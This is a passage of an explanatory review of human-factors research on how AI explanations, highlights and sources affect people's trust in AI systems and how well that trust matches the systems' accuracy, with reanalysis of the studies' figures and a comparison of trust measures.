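Participants preferred plans and smaller problems, but plain steps were better for finding errors. Pipeline Mag's *The AI Plan You Approve Is the One You Check Least* (2026) reports the paper's finding that people located 95.5 per cent of the planted errors in plain steps. They wrongly reported an error in 7.7 per cent of correct reasoning in this format, compared with 19.2 per cent for plans and 20.8 per cent for smaller problems.

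The near-tripling of false alarms may be noise, although Pipeline Mag says it is more than that. The three percentages would fit counts as low as 2 in 26, 5 in 26 and 5 in 24, which would be a difference of only three answers between formats. The preference for plans was also mild. They were the first choice of 26 per cent of people, compared with the 17 per cent an even split would give each format. The experiment does show that a tidy structure brought no obvious gain in checking, although people liked it.

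False alarms can be numerous with an accurate system because most of its answers are correct. If 30 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a false-alarm rate of 7.7 per cent would mean about 75 unnecessary objections, and a rate of 19.2 per cent about 186.

### Sources and contradictions

The best test of what extra content should contain is Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether there were links to three sources. People agreed with the answers this often:

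| What came with the answer | Answer right | Answer wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The differences start below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Kim and colleagues stress that explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, though, and by a rough check, that increase alone could be due to chance. Explanations may have helped people slightly to tell right answers from wrong ones.

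Three links to sources helped more than a paragraph of explanation, although they put far less content on the screen. The links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding the paragraph to the links reversed most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

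People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, agreeing with 69.7 per cent of those answers compared with 83.3 per cent of the other wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such a contradiction. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of them there. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so those questions may have differed in other ways too.

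Theta was right only half the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would answer 65 per cent of these questions correctly with the answer alone, 71 per cent with sources, 75 per cent with explanations and 77 per cent with both. Persuasive text would then appear to help, but the gain would come from people disagreeing with the AI less often.

### Convincing explanations and checkable ones

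These results support the claim that highlights leave out useful content, but only for some tasks. The results on law questions fit the claim well, and the stories that Martens and colleagues tested improved understanding. But if missing content were the main problem, adding it should usually help people reject wrong outputs as well as accept right ones. In the experiments on dropouts, incomes and skin conditions, written reasons often increased acceptance of both right and wrong outputs.

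A simple rule of probability accounts for much of this pattern. Before reading an explanation, a person can express their trust in an answer as odds. After reading it, the odds should change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of such an explanation if the answer is right) / (chance of such an explanation if the answer is wrong)

Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90 per cent of its right answers and 85 per cent of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the answer is right from 95 to only 95.3 per cent. An unconvincing one lowers it to about 93 per cent, so the reader should still accept the answer. Language models can write convincing reasons for almost anything, so their explanations sound convincing nearly as often for wrong answers as for right ones and are nearly worthless as evidence.

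Now suppose the explanation points to something the reader can check, and the check exposes a fault in 60 per cent of wrong answers and 2 per cent of right ones. A reader who finds a fault should lower the chance that the answer is right from 95 to about 39 per cent and reject it. The figures are invented, but they show that a check must find faults far more often in wrong answers than in right ones to justify overruling an accurate system, and that a general feeling that the reasons sound odd is not enough.

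Checkable content can be short, as the factory workers' heatmaps showed, but it has to cover the part that may be wrong. The colours in the highlighted chains of thought often didn't. A fluent paragraph on why a tweet is offensive may add nothing to what a moderator can already see in the tweet. A moderator who opens a link to the original conversation could learn that the "insult" was a joke between friends.

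## Whether trust is what people say or what they do

In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment, people who saw faithful highlights reported less trust in the accurate moderation program but seemed to follow its mistakes more often, which on its own would suggest that highlights increased their trust. The experiment provides very thin evidence of this disagreement between reported trust and behaviour, but later studies have also found it.

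### Following the program into error

Papenmeier and colleagues could observe behaviour because everyone labelled the tweets both without and with the program's help. They took it as a sign of trust when someone gave up a correct label for the program's wrong one. They divided the number of these changes by the number of chances people had to make them, and did the same for changes from a wrong label to the program's right one:

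| Classifier and display | Switched to the program's wrong label | Switched to the program's right label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, no highlights | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.97, faithful highlights | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.97, random highlights | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.76, no highlights | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.76, faithful highlights | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 0.76, random highlights | 0.13 | 0.19 |

With the accurate classifier, people followed a wrong label six times as often when they saw faithful highlights as when they saw none. The researchers suggest that people pay attention when they fill in a questionnaire but may accept a label without much thought, so highlights could affect their answers and their behavior differently. They base this on the photocopier experiment described earlier.

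The paper reports this difference as significant, but the figures of 0.36 and 0.06 come from very few people. Each group had only about 32 people, and each person had at most one chance to follow a mistake by the accurate classifier. If everyone had seen a mistake, the two shares would amount to about 12 people and two people. An accuracy of 0.97 over ten sets of 15 tweets means four or five mistakes in all, so about half of the sets contained none and the real numbers were smaller. One confusing tweet could therefore account for much of the gap.

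Each person who used the classifier with an accuracy of 0.76 saw three or four mistakes they could follow, and the shares for that classifier hardly differ between displays. Perhaps highlights mislead people only when a program is so accurate that they stop checking it, but there were too few people to establish that. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and recommend validating the measure before relying on it.

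### Studies that measured both

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found a mismatch in the opposite direction. Their 80 participants used the lyrics and a 20-second clip to guess whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a simulated AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw a reason for each prediction. ChatGPT had written these reasons around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics, so they did not reflect how the prediction was made.

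People who saw the invented reasons reported more trust, with a score of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. But only seven of them ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with ten who saw no reasons. Those who saw reasons were also more inclined to think it very unlikely that the AI could pick the next winner. Some of the reasons included praise for the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI had information only on the artist, the country and the lyrics. No participant mentioned this, and most of those who commented found the reasons at least somewhat plausible.

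None of these differences is statistically significant, and only 31 people answered the trust questionnaire. The behavioural difference is especially doubtful, because people in both groups switched their answers in an average of 8 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. By chance, the group shown reasons had done better before seeing the AI's answers, getting 70 per cent of songs right compared with 63 per cent in the other group, so they had more cause to keep their answers.

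The same researchers later measured both kinds of trust in a much larger group. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted which university students would drop out, the task described earlier. Half of the participants saw highlights, and half had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

People who reported more trust followed the AI more often, but the correlation was only 0.25 (interval 0.14 to 0.35), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in reported trust therefore accounted for about 6 per cent (0.25 squared) of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. The researchers conclude that the two measures measure different things.

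Some of the weakness of the correlation is probably noise. Agreement rates had a standard deviation of 0.125. If everyone had been equally inclined to agree with the AI, chance alone could have produced a standard deviation of up to about 0.11 over 15 cases. A noisy measure correlates weakly with everything, according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

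Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. If we guess that it is 0.9 for the questionnaire and one third for the agreement rate, the true correlation between the two would be about 0.46. They would then be more closely related than they appear, but still far from interchangeable.

The trust people report and how often they follow an AI can also differ for ordinary reasons. Someone may agree with an AI because they would have given the same answer anyway. Participants who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it just as often, presumably because they had no better way to choose an answer.

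The effect of highlights on reported trust depended on when people saw the AI's answer. Trust was higher with highlights among people who gave their own answer first (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale) and lower among people who saw the AI's answer immediately (3.09 against 3.25). Highlights had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong predictions. Timing cannot explain why trust fell in the moderation experiment, because those participants also answered first.

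### Telling people about a system's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked how well people's trust matched a system's performance, which researchers call calibration. They showed 418 UK adults 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with a heatmap, an AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma and a score for how reliable that prediction was. Before starting, some participants learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the system's output. Others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

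For every picture, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy, both from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated how far these ratings were from six measures of the AI's performance, such as the share of correct predictions. People who learned about the weakness differed from those who saw no examples in how closely their trust matched three of the six measures and in how closely their accuracy estimates matched four. On a general trust questionnaire, the difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how ready people already were to trust AI.

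Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 pictures either, which is unsurprising because participants never found out which lesions were melanomas and so could not tell when the AI was wrong.

For trust in single predictions, the set of pictures people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But much of the difference may arise because calibration compares trust with the accuracy of each set. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70, people whose set was 65 per cent accurate would be 5 points out and people whose set was 85 per cent accurate would be 15 points out, even if nobody had noticed how accurate the predictions were. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

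Ratings of trust and estimates of accuracy were strongly correlated (0.87) in this study. People asked how much they trust a single prediction may mostly report how likely they think it is to be right. Every participant saw heatmaps and none had to make a decision, so the study cannot show whether heatmaps affect trust or whether trust affects decisions.

### People who are subject to a decision

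The largest rise in reported trust comes from a study of people who did not use an AI system. Researchers at UCD Smurfit School and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to the Smurfit School's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation.

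Explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. They also lowered the intention to appeal from 5.26 to 4.46 when they described how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they explained the recommendation.

The researchers attribute most of this to people feeling fairly treated. Respect was the strongest factor and accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust. A moderator deciding whether a tweet is offensive doesn't need respect from the program, but someone who has lost a court case may well feel owed a reason. This would explain why explanations raised trust so much more here than in most experiments with users.

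An explanation could discourage people from appealing whether or not the ruling was correct. This is welcome if the court was right, but it harms them if the court was wrong. The participants could not check the ruling, and saying whether they would appeal in an imagined case is still different from actually appealing.

Across many studies, the link between explanations and trust is positive but weak. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.20 (interval 0.17 to 0.22), which means that explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the main text, but "weak" fits better under the usual conventions, which they cite.

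The narrow interval describes only the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that the true correlation varies across studies with a variance of 0.009, which implies a range from about zero to nearly 0.4. Some explanations are therefore likely to have no effect on trust, while others have a noticeable one. The analysis doesn't separate highlights from other explanations or accurate systems from inaccurate ones, so it cannot show which kinds of explanation affect trust.

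Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, so the average is mostly about what people say. To be included, a study had to report statistics such as correlation coefficients and the reliability of its measures. These are typical of surveys in which people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it. If many of the studies were such surveys, part of the correlation may come from people who like a system and rate it highly on everything.

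### Whether an explanation should raise trust

Researchers also disagree about whether explanations should get people to use accurate systems or make trust match a system's reliability. Under the first aim, an explanation succeeds if it raises trust, because people who distrust an accurate system lose its benefits. Under the second, an explanation should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one.

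*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that trust in an AI should fit the AI's actual ability. It defines trust as a belief that an AI will keep to some "contract", such as labelling posts correctly or not discriminating by race. The person who holds this belief must stand to lose something if the AI breaks the contract. Trust is warranted if the AI's ability to keep the contract causes it.

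In their example, a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if it became less accurate, so the trust is unwarranted, even though the model deserves it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Highlights could have the same effect as the attractive interface if people trust a model more simply because it appears to give reasons.

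Jacovi and Miller propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how good the system really is, and measuring it again. The more trust changes, the more of it is warranted. Papenmeier and colleagues came close to this test by giving different groups classifiers of different accuracy. Faithful highlights almost closed the gap in reported trust between the two better classifiers. The gap was 0.5 points with random highlights and about 0.4 with no highlights.

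Taken literally, the test would favour random highlights, which no designer should want. The random highlights widened the gap by making the weaker classifier look worse, and the difference between 0.5 and 0.4 is too small to mean anything. The test measures whether trust responds to quality, but not whether the level of trust is right, so people who were far too suspicious of both classifiers could still pass it.

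The result can also depend on how researchers measure trust. In the mushroom game, LIME raised players' reported trust in both the good AI and the bad one, but they followed only the good one more often.

Jacovi and Miller would probably object that the moderation experiment did not measure trust. They argue that trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task is uninformative. They suggest studying trust only on tasks that take real effort and have real consequences. For text, they set the effort threshold at around 774 tokens (words or parts of words), or a few minutes' reading. The tweets were far shorter, and a wrong label had no consequences for the participants. Length is a crude measure of effort, and Jacovi and Miller accept that even an easy task can require trust if the stakes are high. But a questionnaire about a made-up moderation tool may well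 measure approval more than trust.

In a separate essay, Atf and Lewis describe the dispute as "trust enforcement" versus "trust empowerment". Enforcement means showing people selected information to get them to trust a system, while empowerment means giving them everything they need to decide for themselves. The bail summaries that left out race and gender are a clear case of enforcement. Atf and Lewis also describe a tension between explanation and trust, because explanations encourage people to examine a system, while fully trusting it means not constantly doubting it. Lower reported trust may therefore sometimes mean people have started to examine the system, which is what many designers hope for.

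When a system is already accurate, the two aims mostly require the same thing, because there is little danger of trusting it too much. They conflict when the system gets worse. Suppose that slang changes and the moderation program's accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.76 over two years. A display that keeps trust high regardless of accuracy would have looked successful at the start, but it would now hide the decline from the moderators.

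### Choosing a measure

Even a measure of behaviour can answer the wrong question. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that several also recorded how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether people were right to do so. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that do, and ten of the studies used at least one of them:

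- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be as close to 1 as possible. With the accurate classifier in the moderation experiment, relative AI reliance was 0.26 without highlights and 0.32 with faithful ones, while relative self-reliance was 0.94 without highlights and 0.64 with faithful ones. If those figures were reliable, they would mean that highlights made people a little more willing to accept the classifier's corrections and much more willing to accept its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations, which include highlights, among the methods with no effect on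 appropriate reliance, though they cite only two studies for this.

Different questions about trust therefore need different measures:

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do users feel that they can trust the system? | Questionnaire | Only weakly related to what they do |
| How often do users follow it? | Rate of agreeing or switching | Higher is not always better |
| Do users follow it when they should? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | An accurate system makes few mistakes to test people on |
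| Does trust depend on how good the system is? | Change in trust when researchers change its accuracy | Doesn't show whether the level of trust is right |
| Do people accept decisions about themselves? | Ratings of fairness, number of appeals | People may accept a wrong decision |

A company whose moderators have to use its program should care most about whether they follow it when they should, since they will use it whatever they think of it. What people say about the program matters more to a company that sells it, because that company has to persuade customers to choose it. Even then, the company would learn more by giving some customers a version with highlights and others a version without them, and counting how many in each group still use the program after a few months.
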